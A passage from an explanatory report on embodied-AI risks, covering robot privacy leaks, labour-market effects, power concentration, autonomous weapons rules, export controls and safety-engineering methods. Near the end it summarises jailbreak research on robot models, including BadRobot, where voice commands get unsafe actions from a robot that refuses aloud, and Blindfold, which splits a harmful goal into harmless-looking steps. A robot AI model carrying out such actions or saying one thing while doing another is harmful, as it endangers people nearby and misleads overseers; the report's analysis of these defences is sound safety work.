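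The robot could recognise the woman's glasses itself and tell the route planner only which region to reach. In Xu and Ayday's test, this reduced the attackers' score for naming the target from 1.000 to 0.077, while the robot still succeeded 99.5 percent of the time. The attackers could still infer the type of room and whether private objects were present as well as before, because the planner still received the layout.

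Respondents in Huang and colleagues' surveys tended to regard depth images as protecting privacy, but these results show that many objects can be identified from their shapes alone, without labels. Makers could also overestimate how well a map protects privacy if they test it only against a weak attack. An attack that used only a summary of the metric map scored 0.405 at detecting private objects, slightly worse than the 0.444 for always giving the most common answer. An attack that could draw on the whole map scored 0.928.

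All of this happened in simulation, and the attackers matched altered copies of a map rather than maps from separate visits. Someone who combined exports over several months could learn considerably more, but Xu and Ayday didn't test this.

### Upload and storage

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and found that his credentials also worked for nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries. He could access their live cameras and microphones and get maps of their owners' homes, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. *A simple attack method provided access to thousands of DJI Romo robovacs*, a notice on an Azerbaijani government security site, attributes the access to a misconfigured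 server.

Azdoufal told The Verge about the flaw, and The Verge contacted DJI. DJI says it had already found the problem itself in late January 2026 and fixed it with automatic updates on February 8 and 10. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, warns that AI coding tools make it easier for people with less technical knowledge to find and exploit such flaws.

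A flaw in SharkNinja's vacuums could let an attacker watch through their cameras, download maps and read Wi-Fi passwords, Digital Trends' *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk* reports. A researcher known as tokay0 extracted a digital certificate from one vacuum and found that it could be used to communicate with others in the same cloud region. The researcher saw more than 1.5 million devices in 24 hours. About 673,000 of them responded in a way that suggested they would accept remote commands, though that doesn't prove that all of them were vulnerable.

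The attacker first needs physical access to one compatible vacuum, but can do the rest remotely. The researcher reported the flaw to SharkNinja in March 2026, and the company had not released a fix when Digital Trends published its report. The flaw is in the company's cloud settings, so owners can't repair it and can only disconnect the vacuum from Wi-Fi.

In both cases the servers accepted a genuine credential and failed to limit it to the right device. Engineers have known for decades how to set such limits. Encrypting the connection wouldn't have helped, because the server would still have sent the data to the wrong person. End-to-end encryption, with the keys held only by the robot and the owner's phone, would protect the video even if the server misdirected it, but it would also prevent the maker's servers from using the images to help the robot.

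### Remote operators and image labellers

Some household robots have remote operators who see inside people's homes as part of their job. According to Popular Science, 1X already sells a household humanoid that often needs some human help. An operator who takes over to find a resident's glasses may also see the resident's antidepressants or a family member.

A robot's maker can blur people in the video sent to remote operators, record every session, and let the owner approve each connection. Xu and Ayday cite research from 2015 on filtering what remote operators see. But an operator looking for a small object needs a fairly clear view, and filtering the video can't stop operators from photographing their screens.

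Makers also employ people to label images so that models can learn from them. In December 2022 the journalist Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that workers had posted pictures from Roomba vacuums in private online groups. One picture showed a woman on a toilet. The magazine obtained 15 of the images, which came from test versions of the vacuum that iRobot had given in 2020 to employees and paid volunteers, who had agreed to send video for training. iRobot had passed the pictures to a contractor for labelling, and said it would end its relationship with that contractor.

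The workers had permission to see the pictures, so better passwords wouldn't have prevented this. iRobot could have blurred people before sending the images, at least where the vacuum didn't need to learn to recognise them. The rest depended on contracts, supervision and how much the participants understood when they agreed.

### Use in training

A recording can affect privacy even if nobody outside the company sees it, because a model trained on it may retain information about the people recorded. Gong and colleagues describe research in which attackers could tell whether a particular recording of a robot's movements had been used to train a vision-language-action model. In another study, a surgical model's internal representations contained enough information about personal style and skill to identify individual surgeons.

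Personalised robots can expose private information in a simpler way. *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy* (2025) points out that anyone with access to a personalised model can infer the previous user's preferences, even if the training data are secure. Suppose the woman teaches her robot to keep her medicine by the bed, then sells it. When the new owner asks it to put some pills away, it takes them to the bedside table, revealing where she kept hers.

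The paper's remedy is a key that changes the model's internal features. The robot follows the user's preferences only when given the right key, and otherwise returns to its general behaviour. Gong and colleagues also describe federated learning, in which each household's robot keeps its recordings and sends the maker only changes to the model. This protects the images from labellers and from a breach of a central archive, but some exposure remains because researchers have sometimes reconstructed training images from such changes.

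None of these methods settles whether the maker should train on the recordings at all. Makers have a strong reason to, because data from real homes is scarce and valuable. Removing one person later is also difficult. Deleting the sister's image from an archive doesn't remove its influence on a model already trained on it, and developers have no accepted way to prove they have removed that influence except by retraining without the image.

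### Sharing and sale

A robot's maker may pass recordings to the police, advertisers or another company. Sharing can serve a good purpose, as when Google retrieved footage from a Nest doorbell camera to help investigate an abduction in early 2026, according to Popular Science. But Perlo and colleagues worry that governments or companies could follow someone around the clock and use what they learn to suppress dissent.

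The company that holds a robot's data can change owners. iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 and agreed to a takeover by Picea, its Chinese manufacturer. A customer who trusted one company with a map of her home may find that another company now controls the map.

Encryption can protect a file in transit, but it can't control what the recipient does after opening it. The main engineering measure is therefore to have less data to share. Any further limits have to come from contracts, laws on police access, and conditions on company sales.

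### Deletion and disposal

The Nest case also raised questions about deletion, because earlier indications suggested that the footage no longer existed. A button marked "delete" may remove a recording only from the owner's view while copies stay on the company's servers.

Old devices can be just as revealing. In *Amazon Echo Dot or the Reverberating Secrets of IoT Devices*, Giese and Noubir (2021) bought 86 used smart speakers and found that the previous owners had not reset 61 percent of them. Even a reset left some data recoverable, because flash memory doesn't immediately overwrite old information.

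Engineers can design a robot to encrypt everything it stores, so that destroying the key makes all of it unreadable, and a laboratory can check whether this works. Destroying the key would probably satisfy the erasure rule in China's planned ethics standard, but it doesn't affect backups, labelled images or trained models elsewhere. An outsider can't easily verify that a company has found every copy.

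### Visitors and passers-by

A woman who buys a robot can read its privacy policy, but her sister neither chose the robot nor read the policy. Under the EU's GDPR, consent must be informed, specific and freely given, and the woman can't give it for another adult. Her sister could ask her to switch the robot off but may feel awkward doing so, particularly if the woman relies on it to get around. Someone who walks past while the robot takes out the rubbish has no chance to consent or refuse.

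The GDPR lets companies process personal data without consent for "legitimate interests", if people's rights don't outweigh these. Companies must still tell people what they are doing and let them object. They can do this with a sign for a fixed camera at a shop door, but a robot takes its camera into places where people don't expect one. A recording light would help a little, but people couldn't tell from it that the company may use the video to train a model.

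To erase a visitor's data, the robot's maker might have to search its archive with face recognition to find every picture of that person, which would intrude on everyone else in the archive. It is better to hide people before storing the video. Choi and colleagues' software can do this because it only has to detect people, without identifying them.

### Who is responsible under the GDPR

The GDPR gives most duties to the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process personal data. A "processor" handles the data on the controller's behalf. Organisations that decide together are joint controllers. People are exempt when they process data for purely personal or household purposes, but the exemption doesn't cover companies that provide the means for that processing.

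When a care home uses a robot, it is fairly clear who is the data controller and who is the processor. The home is the controller because it decides to use the robot to look after residents. A robot maker that stores the data on the home's instructions is a processor. If the maker also trains its own models on the recordings, it becomes a controller for that purpose and needs its own legal justification.

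The law is harder to apply in a private home. It probably exempts the woman while her robot is indoors. The maker is the controller if it uses the images for training. If it only stores her map so that the robot can find the bedroom, it looks more like a processor. The controller would then be the woman, who is probably exempt, so it isn't obvious who should answer her sister's questions.

In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a home security camera that also filmed a public footpath fell outside the household exemption. By the same reasoning, the woman might become a data controller when her robot leaves the house, and have to inform the neighbours. She couldn't avoid this by adjusting the camera once, as a homeowner can with a fixed camera, because a robot's view changes with every task. Lawmakers could instead make the manufacturer responsible for what the robot records outdoors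 by default, since few owners know what it stores.

It is also unclear when the law covers a trained model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, said in December 2024 that models trained on personal data aren't automatically anonymous and that regulators must judge each case.

### Where each step belongs

The tests place the steps differently, mainly because of who would oppose a safeguard and whether an outsider could check it.

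| Step | What decides its place | Placement |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Recording less removes later exposures, but makers may want the data | Engineering, with a legal duty to use it |
| Processing on the robot | Useful methods exist, but leaks vary between homes and some remedies make collisions more likely | Engineering, still partly research |
| Upload and storage | Owners and makers both want to keep intruders out, and the methods are established | Engineering, which security law can make compulsory |
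| Remote viewing | Operators and labellers must see enough to do their jobs | Policy, supported by filters and records |
| Training | The maker intends the collection and gains from it | Policy on permission, engineering to limit what models retain |
| Sharing | No technical measure controls a readable copy that someone else holds | Policy |
| Disposal | A laboratory can check the robot's memory, but not every copy elsewhere | Engineering for the robot, policy for other copies |

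PAISI's placement of the privacy risk best fits upload and storage, the steps its description of the risk focuses on. It fits training and sharing least well. A law can hold the maker responsible for those steps, but checking compliance would require access to the maker's archives and training records. Timing matters most for training. A rule introduced after makers had recorded millions of homes could stop further collection, but regulators would still have to decide what to do about the models already trained on those recordings.

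## Job loss, inequality, concentrated power and malicious development

PAISI lists five risks as especially amenable to technical solutions, and inequality, malicious development and power centralization are not among them. Perlo and colleagues expect technical solutions to fall short on economic and social risks in particular. One common reason for assigning these risks to policy is that job loss, inequality and concentrated power can get worse as robots work better, so engineers have no fault to repair. Another is that in malicious development, the company that would have to build the safeguard is the source of the harm.

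Both reasons are largely right, but a better robot doesn't always harm employment more than a mediocre one, and a malicious maker still depends on parts, software and buyers that other people can control.

### What industrial robots did to jobs and wages

The best-known estimates come from *Robots and Jobs*, in which Acemoglu and Restrepo compared US commuting zones (areas where most people both live and work) between 1990 and 2007. They calculated each zone's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and how fast robots spread through those industries. For example, if carmakers employ a tenth of a town's workers, and carmakers in general add 20 robots per thousand workers, the town's exposure rises by 2 robots per thousand workers, whatever its own factory bought. They used this measure because a town's factories might buy robots when they are already in trouble, so simply comparing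 places with many robots to places with few could mislead.

A working paper estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25 to 0.5 percent. The published estimates are 0.2 percentage points and 0.42 percent, as *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) reports. The areas most exposed to robots had not followed different trends from other areas before 1990, and the effect is distinct from that of imports from China and Mexico.

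NBER's *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* (2017), a summary of the working paper, puts job loss at 5.6 workers per robot within a local area. MIT News, using the published version, gives 3.3 nationally. A lower national figure makes sense, because people everywhere can buy the cheaper goods that automated factories make and spend the savings on other things.

The total effect was small because there were few robots. According to MIT Sloan, the number of robots per thousand US workers grew fourfold between 1993 and 2007, to one. If each additional robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points, that rise of about 0.75 would have lowered it by about 0.15 points, though the share fell far more in some towns.

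Other studies have had different results. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) cites 2021 research that found no net loss of local employment in Germany, because new jobs in business services offset those lost in manufacturing. It also cites studies that found that French and Spanish companies that adopted robots expanded at their competitors' expense. This helps explain how researchers can reach opposite conclusions. If a factory buys robots and hires 50 people while its rivals lay off 80, a study of the factory alone will find that robots create jobs.

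Counting jobs also leaves out what happens to the workers. Kim (2026), cited in the same paper, found that exposure to robots in South Korea reduced workers' compensation claims, especially for permanent disability, so robots may prevent some injuries. But Di Giacomo and Lerch (2026) found that some people who lose their jobs to robots end up on disability benefits.

### Why this evidence is a weak guide to general-purpose robots

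Most industrial robots are programmed to repeat a task in a factory, so data on where companies installed them can't show where robots that follow spoken instructions might be used. Installation and programming have also been a large part of a robot's cost. General-purpose robots are supposed to reduce that cost, so they could spread faster than industrial robots have.

The German result is less reassuring for the same reason. Displaced factory workers could move into new service jobs because robots couldn't do them. If a general-purpose robot could also stock shelves and clean hotel rooms, fewer such jobs would be left. Perlo and colleagues note that automation has historically moved people into work they did comparatively well, but that sufficiently advanced robots could do all physical labour.

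Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, tried to estimate which jobs such robots could affect. They had a language model rate how closely each of 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects, relates to each of the 52 human abilities that a US database uses to describe jobs. Adding up an ability's ratings gives its score *R*. Before rescaling, the exposure of an occupation *o* is

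$$E_o = \frac{\sum_a R_a \, w_{oa}}{\sum_a w_{oa}}$$

where *w* is larger if ability *a* is important in that occupation and workers need a lot of it.

Exposure to robots is highest in construction, farming, transport and production, and tends to be higher in jobs that pay less and require less education. The ranking of 22 job families by this exposure is almost the reverse of their ranking by exposure to language models. About 18 percent of US workers are in industries highly exposed to robots, compared with 43 percent for AI software.

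The index measures how closely the abilities a job requires match what robots are meant to do. It doesn't account for cost, regulation, what current robots can do, or whether robots would replace workers or help them. Airline pilots rank fourteenth out of 774 occupations, although no airline is about to use humanoid robots as pilots. Sartor and colleagues therefore call the index an upper bound and warn that it is better for ranking jobs than for measuring absolute exposure.

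Current robots are well below that bound. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that robots already pick goods reliably in warehouses, but that most handling and assembly tasks remain largely confined to the lab. Past forecasts are another reason for caution. Anthropic cites a prominent estimate that about a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to offshoring, but most of those jobs were still growing healthily a decade later.

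### When a better robot is less harmful

Suppose a worker costs her employer $25 an hour. A robot that does the same work for $24 takes her job and saves only $1. A better robot that does it for $5 saves $20, which the employer might pass on in lower prices. Customers could then buy more, and some of that spending would create work for other people. The worker loses her job in both cases, but other people get almost no benefit from the $24 robot.

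Economic harm doesn't always grow as robots improve. Better robots will probably replace more people, but they also produce larger gains to share. Whether workers get any of those gains depends on competition, wages and taxes. Workers are also likely to benefit less if robots can do the new jobs too. Acemoglu told MIT Sloan that automation technologies generally don't bring shared prosperity unless other technologies create jobs alongside them.

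Engineers have some influence over job loss. They could design a machine that holds up a beam while a builder guides it, or one that replaces the builder. But the construction company chooses which to buy, and if replacing the builder is cheaper, a well-designed assistive machine won't save his job.

### Income support, retraining, taxes and ownership

Perlo and colleagues find that existing laws give limited protection to workers displaced by technology, and describe proposals for sharing the benefits of embodied AI as sparse and abstract. Most of the useful evidence therefore comes from cash payments and retraining schemes unrelated to robots.

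**Income support.** Vivalt and colleagues (2024) studied a US trial that gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group $50 a month. Those who got the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, and their labour market participation was 2 percentage points lower. The effect was modest, but a trial of 1,000 people can't show how prices and taxes would change if everyone got the money. Paying $1,000 a month to 260 million American adults would cost about $3.1 trillion a year, before any savings on other benefits.

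Paying only people displaced by robots would be much cheaper, but someone would have to decide who qualifies. Perlo and colleagues ask what proof a worker would need. If a warehouse buys robots and then stops replacing staff who leave, it dismisses nobody but has fewer jobs for future applicants.

Hyman (2018) studied a US programme that offered retraining and related support to workers who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. Some applicants happened to get more lenient investigators than others, which allowed a fair comparison between workers who received this help and those who didn't. Those who received it earned about $50,000 more in total over the next ten years, although their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. This is encouraging for workers who can move into jobs that robots don't do, but Perlo and colleagues warn that retraining may help less as machines take over more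 jobs.

**Taxes on robots.** In a theoretical model, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) found that a government should tax robots until the workers who can no longer change occupation have retired. The tax would slow the replacement of people who find it hardest to adapt. In practice, the law would have to define a robot, and companies would have a reason to design machines that fall just outside it. The tax could also discourage the use of robots that prevent injuries.

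**Wider ownership.** If most of the income from robots goes to their owners, one response could be to make more people owners. Alaska invests some of its oil revenue in a public fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Jones and Marinescu (2022) found that the dividend had no effect on overall employment, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. A robot fund would be harder to start because Alaska already owned the oil, while a government would have to acquire shares in robot companies through purchases or taxes.

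Perlo and colleagues also mention "universal basic compute", a guaranteed right to use AI systems or robots. This could help someone with a small farm or workshop, but a few hours of robot time would be worth little to a person without land, materials or customers.

These measures can be combined, and they suit different speeds of change. Retraining makes sense if robots replace a few occupations slowly. If they replaced many at once, income support would have to come first, and wider ownership would matter more the longer people stayed out of work.

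### How robot fleets could concentrate power

Alt and colleagues argue that embodied AI would concentrate economic power even more than AI software does. An AI company needs data centres to run its models, but a company with a fleet of robots also needs factories, supply chains and people to service the machines. Those costs favour a few very large companies. Alt and colleagues worry that these companies could capture most of what the robots produce, while people do insecure physical jobs that the machines can't yet manage.

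Such an arrangement could be hard to reverse. Companies redesign buildings around machines, as they already have in some warehouses and ports, and people forget how to do the work. Alt and colleagues compare this to cities built for cars, which planners have struggled for decades to change.

Their political argument is that a coup needs soldiers who are willing to carry it out. If machines can replace most of the soldiers, the number of people who have to agree could fall from thousands to a few leaders. A simple model shows why the number matters. If each of *n* people independently refuses an unlawful order with probability *q*, the chance that nobody refuses is

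$$P = (1 - q)^n$$

If each person independently has a 1 percent chance (*q*) of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is about 1 in 23,000 for a thousand people, but 90 percent for ten. This model exaggerates the protection a large army provides, because a single refusal rarely stops a coup, soldiers influence one another and plotters choose loyal units. Plotters would still find ten loyal people more easily than a thousand.

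Expensive machines don't always end up with a few owners, since small businesses buy trucks and tractors. Robots may also get cheaper. UA.News' *China to restrict robot exports from December 29* (2026) cites Morgan Stanley's estimate that the actuators for a humanoid cost about $22,000 from Chinese suppliers in 2025, against an average of $58,000 from elsewhere. Low prices could let many people and businesses own robots, although buyers would then depend on suppliers in one country.

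Wide ownership of robots might not spread control over them. If a million households own robots that all accept updates from the same company, that company may have more power over the machines than any owner does. This suggests that competition authorities should look at who controls the software as well as who owns the hardware.

Another objection is that robots depend on people to recharge their batteries, repair broken joints and deliver spare parts, so technicians could refuse to cooperate, as soldiers can. Perlo and colleagues regard these hardware limits as a natural restraint but expect it to weaken. Alt and colleagues expect that robots could eventually build and maintain other robots, which would remove much of that restraint.

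A coup also has to produce a working government. Robots could occupy a parliament, but the new rulers would still need judges, tax officials and a public that went to work. This dependence on people is probably the best reason to doubt that an automated army would be enough for a coup to succeed. It offers less protection if the economy is automated too, because rulers who don't need people's labour have less reason to fear a strike.

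The political argument is plausible but speculative. Perlo and colleagues say that fully autonomous military robots are not yet widely used in combat, and no government could currently replace most of its soldiers with them. Even so, a law limiting the automation of the police or army would need to pass while rulers still depend on human officers who would obey the courts.

### Robots built or adapted as weapons

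Malicious development could include a companion robot built to manipulate its owners, but weapons are the most serious case. Companies and governments already build AI-controlled drones to kill. Perlo and colleagues warn that such machines could help small groups cause serious damage and help political leaders suppress dissent.

According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit or when. A military drone isn't an autonomous weapon if a remote pilot selects its targets and decides when to attack, and some autonomous weapons don't use AI.

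Civilian robots can also become weapons. Rediff's *China Imposes Export Controls On Walking Robots* (2026) quotes Song Zhongping, a Chinese military expert, who says humanoids could carry supplies on a battlefield or be modified into lethal weapons. The maker may have no harmful intent, so it could help by making its robots harder to modify. This problem is therefore closer to that of a malicious owner than to malicious development.

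A government that builds autonomous weapons will usually say it needs them for lawful defence, so countries have to agree on what a rule against malicious development forbids before anyone can enforce it.

### International talks on autonomous weapons

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers mines and blinding lasers. On September 4, 2026, a group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript. The group had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules should be binding.

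The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. Countries instead gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules. It wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest.

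Decisions under the convention need consensus. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. In October, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations. Supporters could try to write a treaty outside the convention by majority vote, but it wouldn't bind the military powers that refused to join.

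The laws of war already require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, whatever weapon they use. But they lack a specific rule on how much human control a weapon needs. Such a rule would do little to stop a criminal gang unless governments enforced it at home and controlled the supply of machines that could be used as weapons.

### China's export licences

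China has chosen to control supply by requiring export licences for certain legged robots and for robots that combine legs with wheels, starting December 29, 2026. A robot needs a licence if it meets any one of the criteria below, which come from Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026).

| Criterion | Legged robots | Wheel-legged robots |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | At least 80 kg with batteries or 65 kg without | Same |
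| Stable operation in extreme temperatures | At 55°C or above, or at −30°C or below | Same |
| Communication | Radio or satellite | Same |
| Top speed | At least 20 km/h | At least 25 km/h |
| Range | At least 15 km | At least 25 km |
| Jumping distance | At least 60 cm | At least 100 cm |
| Height of obstacle it can climb | At least 30 cm | At least 80 cm |

The controls also cover powerful joints made for these robots, four types of software and ten types of technology, including the design of dexterous hands. China's commerce ministry says the items have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal.

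The communication criterion must be narrower than it appears, since nearly every modern robot has a radio. An analyst in Head Topics' *China Tightens Export Controls on Advanced Robots Including Four-Legged Robot Dogs* expects the controls to have limited impact because many of Unitree's four-legged models are too small and light to be affected.

Finished humanoids are mostly exempt, on the grounds that they have limited military potential. That rationale is hard to reconcile with Song's warning that they could become lethal weapons. The exemption may be reasonable while humanoids fall over easily, but it will need revisiting if they improve.

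If Chinese suppliers refuse to sell joints to a malicious foreign maker that can't produce its own, that maker can't easily build a strong robot. But export licences don't restrain makers inside China, and the Chinese government, which grants the licences, may approve of a buyer's military plans. The licences also serve commercial and strategic purposes. The US has its own restrictions, including a ban on foreign humanoid and four-legged robots that the Federal Communications Commission announced in July 2026, according to UA.News. Neither government has shown that its measures keep robots away from people who would misuse them.

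### Identifiers that are hard to fake

Engineers can help enforce these policies even when they can't remove the underlying harm. The unalterable identifier in China's planned ethics standard is one example.

A serial number on a metal plate is easy to copy or file off. A better identifier is a secret key inside a chip that erases the key if someone opens it. An inspector's device sends the robot a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the device checks the signature against a public register. A forger who copies the serial number but lacks the key can't pass this check.

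Investigators could use identifiers to trace a weaponised robot back to its exporter and first buyer. Competition authorities could use them to count how many robots one company controls, and tax authorities would need a similar count to tax large fleets.

A malicious maker will leave out the chip, so a missing identifier has to have consequences. Legislators would have to make registration compulsory and let customs officers seize unregistered robots. Countries would also need to share their registers, because a robot that crosses a border leaves the jurisdiction of the country that registered it. Registers that show where people's robots are would need strict privacy rules.

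### Records of use

Perlo and colleagues propose "black boxes" that keep a robot's sensor data and, if possible, its reasoning from the minutes before an accident. A simpler record of what tasks a robot did, for how long and on whose orders could show, for example, that robots took over packing in a warehouse in the same month that the warehouse cut its packing staff. That wouldn't prove that the robots caused the cuts, but it would be better evidence than a displaced worker has now. The record could also show who authorised a robot to use force in an unlawful attack.

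The owner may want to change the record, so each entry *e* can have a digital fingerprint *f* that also depends on the previous one:

$$f_k = H(f_{k-1}, e_k)$$

*H* is a standard function whose output changes unpredictably if any part of its input changes. Altering an old entry therefore changes every later fingerprint. An outside body that regularly receives the latest fingerprint can detect the alteration without having seen the record. The method can't detect events that the robot never recorded.

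Someone needs the legal power to demand the full record. This could be a labour ministry for job losses, and a court or an international investigator for military robots. The law would also have to restrict other uses of the record, since a record of a robot's work can reveal a lot about the people working beside it.

### Checking what software a robot runs

A treaty on autonomous weapons would be difficult to verify because a remotely controlled drone may need only a software update to become autonomous, and an inspector looking at the hardware wouldn't see the change.

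When a machine starts, a secure chip can take a fingerprint of its software and sign that fingerprint. Inspectors could then check that the machine still runs a version they have approved, such as one that requires a person to confirm each target. The same method could show that a licensed robot abroad hasn't acquired unauthorised control software. But someone has to examine the software before approving it, and armies won't readily show their weapons' software to rivals. This would require a binding treaty with rights of inspection, which the Geneva talks haven't yet produced.

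Engineers could also restore part of the check that soldiers now provide. Robots that police or soldiers use within their own country could require digital signatures from several institutions, such as a ministry, a court and a parliamentary committee, before they use force on a large scale. The law would have to give each institution its own key and the right to refuse. A leader who controlled the manufacturer could still have machines built without this requirement, so independent inspectors would need access to the factory and the fleet.

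These tools could themselves concentrate power. A government that can identify every robot, read its records and decide what software it may run could disable its opponents' machines and keep its own running. It would be safer for an independent body to keep the register, for courts to control access to the records, and for no single office to hold all these powers.

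## Combining the responses and checking the sort

Robot registers, activity records and software checks all need engineers to build them and a law to make people use them. Most of the other risks also need both engineering and policy, at least in part. Machine safety has a long-established rule for deciding which measure to try first.

### Design first, then protection, then warnings

ISO 12100, the general standard for safe machine design, gives designers three steps in order of priority, as Keyence's *3-step Method* explains. They first remove the hazard where they can, then add guards and other protection, and finally tell users about the remaining risk. For a robot arm, that could mean using a motor too weak to break a wrist, adding a scanner that stops the arm when someone approaches, and putting a warning in the manual. IDEC, which sells safety equipment, counts emergency stops as protection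 because the hazard remains unless someone presses the button.

In an earlier edition, ISO (2003) explained that features built into a machine are likely to keep working, whereas guards can fail, people can bypass them, and users may ignore instructions. The order therefore puts first the measures that depend least on what people do later.

EU machinery law sets the same order, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. A manufacturer can't just warn about a hazard if an economically feasible design change would remove it. Research can therefore tighten a legal duty without any new law. For example, if engineers make a safer joint cheap enough, manufacturers may no longer be allowed to use a warning label instead.

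Designers have to reassess the machine as they add measures, and a draft revision from ISO keeps this cycle. Reassessment should catch safeguards that create new hazards, such as an emergency stop that makes a humanoid fall over.

Learned controllers are harder to place in this order. It seems better to treat their safety training as protection than as safe design. Design comes first because it is durable, but training can fail in a new situation, and an owner can undo it by fine-tuning the model. A manufacturer might still claim that training counts as safe design, since ISO (2010) applies safe design to control systems as well as moving parts.

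### Risks that aren't mechanical

The order works well for privacy. Gong and colleagues describe a proposal for sensors that discard unneeded detail in the optics, before anything becomes digital, so a readable picture never exists. Blurring the video afterwards counts as protection, and a recording light counts as a warning.

The order works only partly for emotional dependency. A maker can remove manipulative farewells by design, add an off switch and remind users that the robot is a machine. Because the reminder is only a warning, the order gives another reason to expect little from it. But a designer can't remove attachment altogether without removing much of the companionship the owner wanted.

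The order doesn't work for job loss, because the hazard is the robot's purpose. Removing it by design would mean not selling a robot that does the job. The US WARN Act, which Perlo and colleagues list among the limited protections for displaced workers, requires large employers to give notice of mass layoffs. That notice is a warning, and a robot's designer can't provide the stronger measures, such as income support. The order also can't help with malicious development, since it depends on the designer wanting to reduce the risk.

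### When one response waits for the other

A good safeguard may go unused until a law requires it. For example, strangers could watch through some robot vacuums that lacked a well-established safeguard.

A law can also require something that nobody can build or measure. China's planned limit on "excessive" companionship has no published threshold, and engineers don't yet have good ways to make robots meet some of the AI Act's requirements.

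A British rule for drones avoids both problems. Perlo and colleagues report that a drone must be able to return safely to the ground if a system fails or it loses its connection. Engineers know how to build this in, and an inspector can test it by cutting the connection. A similar rule requiring humanoids to stop safely would be premature, because nobody can yet certify how a balancing robot stops.

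Legislators can act before a complete method exists. A proposed US programme for self-driving cars, AV STEP, would make approved manufacturers disclose which simulations they used for training, where the car is meant to drive and how they oversee it. A company can describe its tests truthfully before anyone has decided what counts as passing. Disclosure gives regulators material for writing a stricter rule later, though it doesn't make a robot safe. Perlo and colleagues think the idea could extend to other embodied AI, although it is unclear which US agency would be in charge.

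### How long to keep a robot's records

A company can avoid the conflict that Perlo and colleagues report between two EU retention periods by keeping its records for a year. The Machinery Regulation requires a year and the AI Act at least six months, so a company that has read only the AI Act might delete its records six months too early.

Keeping records for six months or a year is too short for a harm that develops slowly. Suppose a care-home robot gradually discourages a resident from walking, and her family notices after 18 months. If the company kept records for a year, the first six months would be missing. Six-month retention would lose the whole first year, and investigators would probably never see how the behaviour began.

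Keeping everything for longer would help investigators but also preserve a detailed account of the resident's private life. Gong and colleagues suggest combining three techniques. A cryptographic commitment fixes the content of a record without revealing it. Secure hardware can attest that nobody has altered the software. A zero-knowledge proof could let a company show, for example, that the robot stayed below its speed limit without handing over the recording. Each technique solves only part of the problem, and how to combine them is unresolved. A simpler compromise would be to keep model versions and commands for several years and delete video much sooner.

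### Two ways to misread a placement

The Physical AI Safety Institute explicitly says that "amenable" does not mean "solved", but some readers will take it that way. An entry that lists a method but no residual risk is a sign of this error. For example, training can improve decision safety, but even the best models still make many mistakes. A policy entry has the same error when it lists neither a law nor anyone who would have to comply.

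A sort can also mistakenly put a whole category in one group when its parts belong in different ones. When this happens, people who disagree about the placement have different examples in mind. Someone thinking of a hacked robot vacuum will call privacy an engineering problem, while someone thinking of training data will call it a policy problem. Both are right about their own example, so splitting privacy into two entries should settle the disagreement.

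### Safeguards that don't match the risk

Gong and colleagues find that defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks on robot models often come from text-only systems. Tests of these defences tend to measure whether the model refuses in words, not what the robot does. One attack in their review, BadRobot, used voice commands to get unsafe actions from models that seemed well behaved in text. A robot can refuse aloud and then carry out the action. Another attack, Blindfold, hides a harmful goal in a series of steps that each look harmless. If the only evidence for a robot's safeguard is a refusal rate, whoever sorted the risk has probably assumed that a chatbot's safeguard will work on a robot.

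Many defences also need access that the robot's maker may not have. Gong and colleagues' table of representative studies on the model layer lists 23 attacks, 12 of which require no access to the model's internals. It also lists seven security defences, of which six require full access to the model and one requires partial access. A manufacturer that rents a closed model from another company is exposed to many of the attacks but can't install most of the defences. The defences may exist, but the duty to use them has to fall on the model's provider.

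A third mismatch occurs when a safeguard treats only the symptom, as when a monitor blocks dangerous movements but the corrupted model stays in service. This mismatch shows up as an entry in which nobody is responsible for repairing the source. Gong and colleagues add that few studies measure how much a defence reduces the robot's performance. This gap matters more for robots than for chatbots, because seeing or moving less well can itself make a robot dangerous.

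### One fault in a whole fleet

A fleet of robots can pose a much larger risk than the failure rate of one robot suggests. In an invented example, each robot in a fleet of 100,000 has a one in 10,000 chance of a dangerous failure on any day. If the failures are unrelated, about ten robots fail each day, and more than 20 rarely fail on the same day. If the same event triggers a fault that every robot shares, all 100,000 fail together about once in 27 years, and none fail on other days. The average is ten failures a day in both cases, and testing a single robot couldn't distinguish them.

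Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes. If *N* robots each fail with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two robots' failures, the standard deviation of the daily total is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{N p (1-p)\,[1 + (N-1)\rho]}$$

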